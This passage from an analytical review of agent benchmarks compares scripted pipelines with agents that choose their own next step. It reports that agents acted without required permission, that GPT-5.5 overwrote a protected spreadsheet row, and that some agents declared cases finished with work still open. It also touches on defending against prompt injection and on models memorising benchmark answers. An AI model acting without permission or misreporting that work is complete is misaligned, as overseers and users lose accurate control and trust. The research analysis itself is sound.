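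One of the terminal tasks is to install a code editor extension from a file whose location is in the request. Anyone could write the single command needed without seeing the machine, so the task is scriptable in the strictest sense. Another task is to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A short Python script can do this, but the request doesn't name the file, so the agent must first find out which spreadsheet is open. A program could look that up. An agent might instead examine the data before writing its Python, run the code, read an error and try something else. That would be replanning, even if the agent never used the mouse.

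Conversely, a task that requires clicking may need no decisions. A typical OSWorld task, such as filling the background layer of an open image with green, takes six actions, which might be the same six clicks every time. The terminal-only share therefore reflects which interface tasks need, and could be higher or lower than the share that a program written in advance could complete.

Epoch AI's percentages are also based on judgment. One author categorised every task and the other checked a random sample, but they didn't write a script for each task.

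They also found that about 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to say so. A script that gave that answer to every request would pass all of them. These are apparently the 30 tasks that Foerster and colleagues counted as passed for every system. In another task, the agent is told to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet. The grader accepts any decrease in zoom, so one fixed action is enough.

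Ambiguous requests are harder to plan for without seeing the screen. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on each of three slides. On two of the slides, several text boxes form a group, so "the first text box" could mean the top box or the whole group. A planner that hadn't seen the slides wouldn't know the request was ambiguous.

When Epoch AI wrote its review, the best agents scored almost 70%. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed a top score of 90.2%, and a score of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 without a separate channel for running code. Claude Fable 5 could still have written scripts, because an agent can open a terminal with the mouse. Epoch AI saw a model without code tools install Python packages to edit spreadsheets.

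High scores also make the earlier results easier to interpret. If an agent solves 90% of OSWorld, the 29.0% of tasks that the plans solved with UI-TARS must make up between 21% and 32% of the agent's successes. Planning can solve at least this much, since the result comes from older planners with three attempts per task.

A task's final state shows little about how the agent reached it. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower score could reflect mistakes or legitimate shortcuts that skipped a subgoal, so it doesn't show how much the agent had to decide during the task.

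### Replaying what worked last time

A script's author who has watched an agent complete the task has much more information than a planner that hasn't seen the screen. *PreAct* (Li, 2026), a system from Pine AI, uses this information by having a model turn an agent's first successful run into a small program that checks the screen before each action. To add a contact, for example, the program confirms that the contact form is open, types the first name, confirms that the next field is available, and so on. It takes the name and number as inputs, so it can add other contacts. When the same kind of task comes up again, the program runs without calling a model to choose the steps. If a check fails, the full agent takes over.

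On web tasks, successful replays were 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent. But Li's samples are small: six OSWorld tasks repeated five times, 15 tasks on an Android phone and 12 on one WebArena site.

Some replays ran to the last step and still left the task undone. On OSWorld, this happened in all five repetitions of a spreadsheet formula task, four of a chart task, and two of a task to clear the browser history. The tasks and starting states were the same as in the successful runs, so a need for new decisions can't easily explain these failures. Li attributes them to something the model lost when it converted the recorded run into a program. On the phone, a program for adding a contact filled in the form and pressed Save, but no contact appeared because one field hadn't updated.

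PreAct therefore runs each new program from a clean start and keeps it only if the benchmark's grader passes the result. Without this test, the agent solved an average of 2.4 fewer tasks out of six in the second round on OSWorld than in the first. With the test, it solved 0.2 more. The agent redoes any task that has no working program, so the second figure doesn't measure how often replays succeed.

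The web programs were more fragile. The test rejected about 83% of them, often because they identified parts of a page by exact patterns that no longer matched, or read a value that had since changed. A model call to find the right element might have helped here without changing the plan. The OSWorld programs did not transfer to new tasks either. The system averaged 56% on 30 unseen tasks with a library built from the six tasks, compared with 67% in a single run without the library. It sometimes chose a program for the wrong application because the two requests shared words.

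Li also had the programs on Android run their actions without checking the screen. In three matched runs, they completed an average of 0.67 fewer tasks out of 15. According to Li, the drop was small because short benchmark tasks rarely produce anything unexpected during a replay. The agent could still step in when an action failed, so the true effect of not looking may be larger.

### When the task changes along the way

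*OSWORLD 2.0*, a successor from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, appeared in June 2026. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, up from about 30.

Length alone makes a fixed plan less likely to succeed. If each call has a 1% chance of running into something the plan doesn't cover, a plan with 30 calls would finish 74% of the time, and one with 318 calls only 4% of the time. Real surprises aren't independent, and good plans include retries, but the planner still has to anticipate many more surprises in a longer task.

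The tasks also depend on more information that nobody can know at the start. The benchmark's designers labelled each task with its difficulties, and a task can have several. The last column of this table gives an assessment of what each difficulty would require of a program written in advance.

| Difficulty | Share of tasks | What the program would need |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary facts that the request doesn't state | 40% | To know where to look for them |
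| Conflicting or outdated information | 36% | A rule for deciding which source to trust |
| New messages during the task | 9% | Repeated checks, and a response to whatever the messages require |
| Screen elements that keep changing | 6% | Fast sensing |
| A need to ask the user | 6% | To recognise what is missing |

In one task, an agent preparing an expense claim has to read the company's guidelines, collect receipts from email, match them to bank records and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A program with model calls might handle these steps if its author knew about the earlier report. But then a new email changes the claim, and the evidence contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

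A purchase-order task is harder to plan. While the agent is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. A program could check for messages before each purchase and ask a model whether the purchase is still allowed. That would handle new limits on steps already in the program. But if a message requires a step the program doesn't contain, the system has to replan.

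Changing screens don't always require judgment. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving, and agents miss its close button because it has moved by the time they click. A simple program with no judgment would do better than a model that thinks for several seconds, if it used feedback from the screen to track the button quickly enough.

At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. This low score doesn't show that the other 79% need judgment during the task. For example, one task is to build a three-dimensional part from an engineering drawing. The drawing gives the dimensions, so someone who has read it could write the whole program in advance. Agents fail this task because they get the geometry wrong.

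The two strongest model families failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between those and the visible interface. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5's approach worked well on structured tasks but less well when a constraint appeared only in the visible workflow. The comparison uses one run per task, and the models also differ in other ways, so their approaches may not explain the different failures.

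Agents have improved a lot since June. Steel.dev, which collects published results, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of tasks and scored 77.9% with partial credit. The tasks and grading were modified, however, so these scores are hard to compare with those at launch. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, so when a task changes along the way, an agent that follows its original plan and ignores a late message can still earn most of the points.

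## How much tool-calling work follows a fixed sequence?

On a desktop, a plan can fail because a button isn't where the planner expected. Agents that call tools, such as a database query or a fare calculator, don't have that problem. This makes it easier to compare planning in advance with choosing one step at a time, and several groups have done so using the same model for both.

### One long plan or many short ones

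In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer about 3,000 questions from databases and Wikipedia in two ways. In the first, the model called one tool, read the result and chose the next call. In the second, it wrote out every call before making any. Both used the same tools, the same ten worked examples in the prompt, and the same instructions except for the line about when to plan.

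One example is "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" The plan has four calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, follow the link to Instagram's parent, and compare the two companies' employee counts. The plan doesn't have to name Meta. It refers to the earlier step's output, and the software fills in the name when that step returns. The calls are set in advance but their inputs can depend on earlier results, so the plan is a small static program rather than a fixed action sequence.

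The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on three of the five datasets. The first two use structured databases, and the third uses Wikipedia.

| Model | KQA Pro, whole plan / single steps | GrailQA, whole plan / single steps | HotpotQA, whole plan / single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4 / 80.6 | 72.5 / 72.6 | 57.2 / 60.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.1 / 91.2 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 60.5 / 59.3 |
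| Qwen3-235B | 83.4 / 84.8 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 51.7 / 61.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.8 / 87.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 | 54.5 / 51.9 |

Across all five datasets, the two methods scored within four points of each other in 17 of 20 comparisons. Both did worse on questions that needed longer chains of calls, and in most settings their scores fell by about the same amount. When choosing single steps, the model read between 1.3 and 4.7 times as much text as the planner did, because it had to reread the tool descriptions before every call.

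Whole plans did better in two of the three lopsided comparisons, both with Gemini 3 Flash. When a call failed, Gemini often made the same call again. It repeated a call on 29% of GrailQA questions when choosing single steps and on 2% when writing whole plans. Its 15-point gap on that dataset therefore probably has more to do with this one model's repeated calls than with planning ahead. In the third comparison, Qwen3 scored ten points higher on HotpotQA when choosing single steps. The tools there take a question in ordinary English, so the best wording for the second search may depend on what the first one returned.

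The whole-plan agents could also replan, but only after a call returned no valid result. In one HotpotQA example, Gemini had to work out which of two film directors was also a writer and producer. When it chose one step at a time, it searched for John Schlesinger's occupations, got an error, and repeated the search. When it wrote whole plans, it moved on to the other director after the first errors and then reworded its question about Schlesinger.

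Otani and colleagues also made the tools stricter, so more calls returned nothing. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for both methods in most settings, so looking again only after a failure seems to work about as well as looking every time.

These accuracy figures combine plans that ran as written with plans that the model revised, so they don't measure the share of questions that a program written in advance would answer. The tools also make some decisions, as the exchange tool in τ-bench does. If a plan used a slightly wrong name for a database field, the software searched for similar names and a language model checked the candidates.

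### A program that never reads the email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL gives the planner no access to the content. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planner receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, uses a second model to extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder. As in Piet and colleagues' design, the second model can supply a value but can't add a step.

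On AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in 2025, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent. The tasks that both solved must make up between 61% and 77% of the benchmark, so CaMeL's programs completed between 73% and 92% of the tasks that the agent solved.

The two totals don't show which tasks account for the seven-point gap. The clearest candidates are tasks that need replanning because the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a message. But some of the gap may have nothing to do with planning, because CaMeL also checks where each piece of data is allowed to go. Willison explains that it may ask the user for approval before sending anything to an unfamiliar address. A check like this could stop a task even if its plan was correct.

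### A ticket machine with three calls

*MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) includes a simpler script as a baseline. The benchmark has 955 cases in which a language model runs a ticket machine for one of six metro systems. The model reads a description of the system's rules, calls tools for routes, fares and disruptions, and submits a final screen for the machine to display. The baseline script, which contains no model, calls the route planner, then calls the fare calculator, then submits the result.

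The script scored 84.6 on the 238 cases Hendriks held back for testing, counting only the part of the grade that doesn't need a model as a judge. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 93.6. Several small models did worse than the script, including Mistral Nemo 12B, which scored 57.5.

Each score is a percentage of available points, and a case can earn points for up to 14 things on this part of the grade. The script therefore did not necessarily solve 84.6% of the cases or match 90% of the best model's successes. A script would score 80% if it earned eight points out of ten on every case, with no case entirely right, or if it got eight cases in ten perfect and earned nothing on the others. The score of 84.6% is compatible with anything from no perfect cases to about 85% of them.

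A script can also earn some of the points easily, because the grader rewards calling the expected tools, not inventing others, and submitting a screen in a valid format. Code written for the machine does all of this automatically. But a script could score nine points out of ten and still give the passenger the wrong ticket or charge the wrong price.

The scores by category are more informative. They use the composite grade, which adds eight measures of response quality, six of them judged by a model. The second column gives one strong model's score in each category, to show what was possible.

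| Type of case | Script | A strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | 93.5 | 97.7 (GPT-5.6 sol) |
| Fares | 91.7 | 97.7 (a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B) |
| Policy changes | 73.3 | 96.9 (GPT-5.6 sol) |
| Accessibility | 69.7 | 91.1 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| Opening hours and other time limits | 52.1 | 87.2 (GPT-5.4) |

Hendriks concludes that models are most useful in cases that need a decision beyond passing on a tool's output. The scores fit that conclusion, but the decision needn't happen at runtime. To check whether the last train has left, a programmer could add one line to the script that compares two times. Hendriks points out that existing ticket machines run on programmed rules, and that operators pay developers to change the code whenever a station closes or a fare changes. A model that reads the new rule from a text file would save them that work, which is a good reason to use one. But the rule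 is available before the passenger arrives, so the low scores mostly reflect what a three-call script left out.

The script's task was also easier because it read closures and opening hours from structured fields in the case file and didn't have to extract them from text.

### Handing the agent the plan

Researchers can also give the model the plan and have it carry out the task, rather than replace it with a script. Any improvement then measures how much of the difficulty lay in finding the plan.

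*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) did this with 47 simulated cases based on the work of patient advocates, who help people get care after a doctor has recommended it. In one case, a patient with two kinds of public insurance needs a new walker, and the agent must find out which plan pays, get a prescription and place the order. To earn a "strict pass", an agent must reach every required outcome, have permission for each protected step, confirm each fact before using it, and take no prohibited actions.

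Before accepting a case, Vasudevan and colleagues had software search the full simulation for a safe route to all the outcomes, then replay that route using only the tools available to an agent. They later gave these routes to two models, which ran each case three times.

| Model | Strict passes without the route | With the route |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 44.0% | 97.2% |

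The tools, the grader and the simulated clinics stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the route. These two models followed a plan easily but struggled to find one. Longer routes were harder to find, and across the 47 cases, the length of the verified route predicted failure better than the benchmark's own difficulty score did.

The software replayed a fixed route through every case, so in one sense all of this work is scriptable. But the route's author could see the whole simulation. An agent starts with a short brief and a few contacts, and often learns whom to call next only from the previous call. Someone with the same brief couldn't have written the route. The 91.5% also comes from a model that could still react if something went wrong, so it isn't a script's score, even with the answer supplied. For both reasons, the result isn't evidence that 90% of this work is scriptable.

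A fixed route also passed under strict grading. The simulated patient gives the same answer on every run, so a route that asks for consent at the right point always satisfies the grader. Strict grading does catch many careless agents, since across 14 models, 28% of the runs that reached every outcome broke a rule, most often by acting without a required permission.

Giving an agent information is less effective than giving it the sequence of steps to follow. In March 2026, Sierra released a set of customer-service tasks whose rules are scattered through a large collection of documents. The best model solved 25.5% of the tasks on the first try. When Sierra gave agents the relevant documents directly, success reached only about 40%, because the agents still had to work out which steps the rules required and in what order.

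### Fixing a customer's phone

τ²-bench has its own version of the supplied plan. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom service desk to the airline and the shop. The customer's phone has one or more faults, such as airplane mode left on, and only the simulated customer can change the phone's settings. The agent has to work out what is wrong and talk the customer through the repair.

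GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks. When Barres and colleagues removed the customer and let the agent operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. In a separate test, they kept the customer but gave the agent the correct list of tool calls for both the agent and the customer. Both models improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. A more detailed troubleshooting guide improved results slightly when the agent had no list but worsened them when it had one. Barres and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions confused the agent.

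Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, repeated the test with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. The model solved 31 of 114 telecom tasks by itself and 106 with the list. The list names the repairs that the phone in each task needs, so whoever wrote it knew the answer, as in the patient cases. The harder test is whether a program can find the faults without being told what they are.

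Vatsa and Eiers built a controller that uses simple text-matching rules to extract a few facts from each message: what kind of problem the customer has, whether it is fixed, whether anything is blocking a repair, and which checks remain. The controller then sends a prepared instruction for the next check or calls a tool. If it can't interpret a reply, it can pass the turn to a language model. The version without a model instead asks the customer to describe what is on the screen.

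The controller runs its checks in an order calculated beforehand. If $p_i$ is the share of past cases with fault $i$ and $c_i$ is the number of customer turns needed to check for it, the program ranks the checks by

$$\frac{p_i}{c_i}$$

within each stage of the company's troubleshooting guide. Roaming was switched off in 74% of past picture-message cases and takes 1.2 turns to check, so its value is about 0.61. A SIM card fault was present in half of them but takes 2.86 turns, so its value is about 0.18. In other domains, where one choice affects later ones, Vatsa and Eiers calculated the best move for each situation by standard optimisation methods.

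| System | Tasks solved, of 114 | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen with a checklist in its prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen with the checklist and prepared messages | 99 | 19.4 |
| Qwen with the correct list of actions | 106 | 18.0 |
| Controller with no model | 90 | 0 |
| Controller, with Qwen for unclear turns | 102 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 111 | 17.0 |

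The controller with no model, a static program, solved 79% of the tasks. Since Claude Opus 5.5 solved nearly all of them, the two must share between 87 and 90 successes. A static program therefore completes between 78% and 81% of the tasks that Opus solves, which is one of the tightest estimates available for any benchmark.

The calculated order made little difference. With Qwen handling the unclear turns, the program solved 102 tasks in the calculated order, 103 in the guide's order and 97 in random order. It did better than Qwen alone mainly because it kept running checks. In 76 of the 83 tasks that Qwen failed by itself, Qwen handed the customer to a human while there were still checks to try. Similarly, 71% of the patient-advocacy agents' incomplete runs ended because the agent declared the case finished with required work still open. A program working through a fixed list doesn't stop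 early, and this advantage over an agent has little to do with judgment.

### What the controller's author knew

Vatsa and Eiers directed a coding agent to write the program and gave the agent the troubleshooting guide, the tools, 1,175 training tasks with their faults, and well over a thousand recorded conversations. They built three versions, each new one correcting what had failed in the previous test. They froze each version before drawing its test tasks at random, so the program couldn't contain the answers, but the training and test tasks came from the same generator.

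Sixty further tasks each contained a type of fault absent from the training tasks. Qwen solved 22 of them alone and 42 with the first controller. The controller helped because its checks come from the guide, so it still checks for unfamiliar faults, only later. Someone with only the guide could therefore probably write a fairly good program, although Vatsa and Eiers didn't test one.

The simulated customer also makes the program's job easier. Barres and colleagues gave the customer tools that return readable text in a predictable form, to stop the model playing the customer from improvising. They found that the simulated customer made errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in the shop and 47% at the airline. Text-matching rules work well on the customer's predictable replies. A real customer might say "the little plane thing is there sometimes," and the program would need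 a model to interpret that.

The method was less useful in τ²-bench's shop. The agent alone succeeded in 66 of 80 attempts, and three versions of the controller succeeded in 61, 66 and 66. The model still did most of the interpretation, because these controllers left it to match the customer's description to a product and a payment method. A better script for the shop may be possible, but these results suggest that the telecom figure isn't typical of customer service.

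Vatsa and Eiers tried three other kinds of work:

- **Ordering stock.** The program made every decision without a model and scored 0.625 on the benchmark's scale of profit, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. On 60 sampled cases it also beat Claude Opus 5.5, by 0.598 to 0.560. They developed its forecasts while looking at results on the whole benchmark, so the lead may be somewhat too large.
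- **Handling failed software tests.** The program had to decide whether each failure was a real fault or a random one. It cost $14.16 per failure, no better than the $13.23 for a rule that reruns the test once and then asks a person.
- **Repairing the SymPy code library.** Only 15% to 22% of the agent's turns had content that the program could fix in advance, mostly repeats of a test that the agent had already written. The agent solved 19 of 63 attempts with the program and 14 without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

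When an agent orders stock, it chooses only a quantity, and arithmetic does this better than a language model. An agent that ordered well would still look as if it were using judgment throughout, because ordering involves a great deal of uncertainty. In SymPy, the agent has to write the repair itself because it can't select one from a list of possible actions.

### Turning recorded runs into programs

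Most companies lack a troubleshooting guide and a thousand labelled cases, but they may have recordings of their agents at work. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) tried to turn such recordings into programs. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 56 recurring jobs, each in three versions.

Many of the agents' tool calls in these recordings are easy to remove. In the median job, 51% of calls either looked up how a tool works or exactly repeated an earlier call. Documentation would make the look-ups unnecessary. Some repeats have a purpose, such as confirming that a change went through, so the share of wasted calls may be below 51%.

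Telling which steps depend on each other is difficult. Two calls may be consecutive because the second uses a result from the first, or only because the agent made them in that order. El Yadouni and Li count a call as dependent on an earlier one only if it uses a value that can't have come from anywhere else. On a set of travel dialogues with known answers, 93% of the dependencies proposed by an automatic version of this rule were correct, compared with 58% for assuming that every call depends on the one before it.

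They then compiled one job, requesting money from a friend on the payment app Venmo, into a program. The three recordings contained 34 calls, and the program needed 11. In each of three tests, they let the program use only the ways of finding the friend that appeared in two of the recordings, then ran it on the third. It passed all seven checks in two of the tests. In the other, the friend wasn't on the app's contact list, and neither recording showed an agent looking in the phone's address book. The program stopped without requesting any money and passed one check of seven.

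This amounts to two tasks out of three, but El Yadouni and Li transcribed the program into simulator calls by hand and wrote special rules to extract names and amounts from the request. A working system would need a model or more code to do this.

They first claimed that the program needed both ways of finding the friend, but withdrew the claim after discovering that the phone's address book alone was enough for all three versions. In their first correction, they wrongly reported that the app's own list worked for only one version, because their test software had left out the search term and checked only the first page of names. After they fixed the software, the list worked for two versions.

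Someone who uses an agent's behaviour to estimate how much runtime judgment a task requires could easily make the same mistake. A recording shows the route the agent took, but not which other routes would have worked. An agent may seem to choose between two address books when the task didn't require that choice, and counting such choices would overstate how much judgment the task requires.

The compiler refused a second job, updating a Spotify playlist from a to-do list. The recordings didn't show whether the agent had added the songs or removed them, and a program that guessed wrong would damage the user's playlist. This was a flaw in the recordings, since the original request presumably stated which one the user wanted. El Yadouni and Li attempted only these two of the 56 jobs. They haven't measured what share would compile, which they consider the most important number for anyone thinking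 of using the method.

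## How much coding success needs an agent that chooses its own next step?

Vatsa and Eiers could script little of the work on the SymPy library because the agent had to write the repair. But writing a repair is a different skill from deciding what to look at next, and researchers can use coding benchmarks to separate the two.

A coding agent's answer is a patch, a fixed text that lists which lines to remove and add. Anyone who has the reference solution can apply it without looking at the code. It is harder to tell whether writing the patch required facts from the code, and whether a model had to choose which facts to gather.

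Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench. Each task gives the system a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and the project's code from before the developers addressed it. The system returns a patch, and hidden tests check whether the patch works and whether it breaks anything else. Two common subsets are SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks that people checked. According to Epoch AI, the Verified tasks are mainly simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

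*Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) argues that SWE-bench has no inherent need for exploration. All of the code is available from the start and changes only when the system changes it, so a model that can take in enough text could read the whole project and answer once. Running the code is a partial exception, because a model may not be able to work out the output by reading, even though the output follows from the code.

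### A fixed pipeline that beat most agents

In 2024, most developers were building agents that searched files, edited code and ran tests in whatever order the model chose. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked in *Agentless* whether that freedom was necessary. Their system always goes through the same three phases.

1. **Locating the fault.** A model sees the issue and a tree of the project's file names, and lists the files most likely to need changes. A text-similarity search adds candidates, and the system keeps three files. The model then sees only the headings of the classes and functions in those files and picks the relevant ones. Finally, it reads their code and picks the places to edit. The system runs this last step four times to get four sets of places.
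2. **Writing repairs.** For each set, the model writes ten candidate patches, which makes 40 in total. Each patch quotes the code to replace and gives the replacement, so the model doesn't have to count line numbers.
3. **Choosing one.** The model writes up to 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. Ordinary code runs them on the unrepaired project, discards those that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It then runs the project's existing tests and the new test on every patch, and submits the most common patch among the survivors.

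Agentless is a program that calls a model. The model does difficult work at every stage but never chooses the next step. Agentless solved more SWE-bench Lite tasks than any open-source agent of the time.

| System | Model | Tasks solved, of 300 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 96 (32.0%) | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 92 (30.7%) | Not reported |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 74 (24.7%) | $0.14 |
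| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 (23.0%) | $1.62 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 55 (18.3%) | $2.53 |
| CodeStory Aide (commercial) | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 129 (43.0%) | Not reported |

Agentless solved 38.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.2% for SWE-agent with the same model. OpenAI used Agentless to report coding scores for GPT-4o and its o1 models.

A pipeline with a fixed order can't go back to correct a wrong choice. Agentless still had the correct places to edit among its candidates in 82% of the Lite tasks after choosing files, in 58% after choosing classes and functions, and in about half after the last step. An agent that opens the wrong function can search again. Xia and colleagues found that commercial agents did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue about where the fault was, though some of those agents also used different models.

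Many issues contain clues. In Lite, about half identify the file to change, 10% spell out all the steps of the solution, and another 4% include the exact patch. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of 251 patches by SWE-agent, in which the issue contained the complete solution in 33% of cases. An agent that solves such a task may have done little more than copy the answer into the right file.

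### Pipelines and single passes with newer models

Jiang and colleagues went further and removed most of the pipeline. They filled the prompt of a Gemini model, which can take in one or two million tokens, with as much of the project as would fit and asked for a patch. If the project was too large even without comments and tests, the model ranked the files based on their names, and the software added them in that order until the prompt was full. The system wrote eight patches per task and chose one by running tests and taking a vote, as Agentless does.

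They compared this with Agentless and with OpenHands, an open-source agent, on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Single pass | Agentless | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6% (Gemini chose the files) | 45.2% | 58.0% |

With the Gemini models, an agent that chose its own steps did worse than a system that chose none, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the agent was well ahead. It solved 58.0% of tasks and Agentless solved 45.2%, so at least 22% of the agent's successes were tasks that Agentless failed. The systems also differ in how well they suit each model. Agentless scored 11% with Gemini 1.5 Pro until Jiang and colleagues fixed the way it read the model's replies. The single pass cost the most, at $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for OpenHands and $0.25 for Agentless.

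Single-pass systems had improved greatly. In Xia and colleagues' table, systems that retrieved a few files and made a single request for a patch solved between 0.3% and 4.3% of Lite. The tasks in Verified differ somewhat from those in Lite, but most of the improvement must come from better models and longer prompts. So the share of coding tasks that need an agent falls as models get better at writing a correct patch from what they are given.

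Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model both to fix bugs and to write tests. In *Kimi-Dev*, they report that it scored 60.4% on Verified, the best fixed-pipeline result in their comparison. The pipeline generates 40 patches and 40 tests for each task. With one of each, it scored 48.0%. After further training on 5,000 recorded agent runs, the same model scored 48.6% as an agent with one attempt, so its freedom to choose steps brought almost no advantage. Yang and colleagues still expect that agents can ultimately do better, because a fixed workflow works poorly when a repair needs several rounds of changes.

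Developers now mostly report agent scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists 82.6% for GPT-5.5 and 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, both in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop in which the model types commands. GPT-5.5 scores 22 points higher than Kimi-Dev's pipeline, but it is also a much stronger model, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the loop. Given the two scores, the pipeline must have solved between 52% and 73% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved, so at least half of GPT-5.5's successes didn't require an agent that chooses its own next step. The true share is probably higher, because a pipeline built around GPT-5.5 would probably beat Kimi-Dev's, which uses a 2025 model.

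### Finding the faulty file from memory

A model may also need fewer observations because it has seen the project before. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks.

They repeated the test on other issues to find out whether this result came from memory. The values here are for o3 and come from the paper's charts, which differ from its text by a few points.

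| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues that don't mention a file path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch | 55% | 47% |

The decline suggests that o3 remembered some of the Verified tasks. Liang and colleagues found more direct evidence. Given only the code just before a change, Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 32% of the Verified tasks. A good programmer might guess some of the shorter passages, but a correct guess is less likely when the prompt doesn't mention the bug.

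Memory of particular tasks can't explain everything, though, because the model can also name the file for half of the newer issues. One Verified issue, for example, reports an error in `RidgeClassifierCV` and includes a line that imports scikit-learn's `linear_model` package, so someone who knows how the library is organised could make a good guess at the file. If the newer issues are otherwise equally hard, remembering particular tasks accounts for about 17 of o3's 76 points, and general knowledge of the projects and inference from the issue account for the rest.

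In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by disguising the projects. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it did. Their software changed the names in the agent's commands back to the real ones, so the tests still worked.

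The disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on Verified from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made little or no difference. The agents also took more steps, and spent over 80% of the extra steps exploring the project. On one Django issue, an agent took 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times.

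The new names also removed information that a newcomer would use. A programmer can infer something about what a class does from the name "Query", but "Ledger" would mislead them. Chen and colleagues tested whether this mattered on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.3% both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise doesn't make an unfamiliar task much harder. But 17.3% is only 19 tasks, too few to rule out a drop of several points.

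A model can skip the search if it has memorised which file to change or can infer it, but only inference can help with a company's private code, which the model hasn't seen. A model that has seen the project is like someone writing a script for a website they have already visited, while a model that has seen the patch is like someone writing the script when they already know the answer. Having seen the patch may still not be enough. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes a model that had memorised a one-line repair but put it in the wrong function, so the repair failed.

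### What came after SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Xia and colleagues had found the same kind of fault in SWE-bench Lite, where a hidden test might require an exact error message that the issue never mentions, so a model could pass only by a lucky guess or by having seen the answer.

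Several successors try to prevent memorisation by using newer issues. SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench keep adding issues, so researchers can select ones newer than the model. SWE-bench Pro, another successor, is harder for current models. *ChainSWE* (2026) lists scores on it of 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, both about 20 points below their scores on Verified. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes other successors that cover more programming languages, bugs involving images, and feature requests.

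Using newer issues makes it less likely that the model has memorized the patch, but it doesn't make an agent necessary. The project is still a fixed set of files available from the start, and a pipeline can attempt a new issue just as it would an old one. Testing whether the successor benchmarks depend more on choosing steps would require running a pipeline and an agent on them with the same model.

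### Agents that read before they edit

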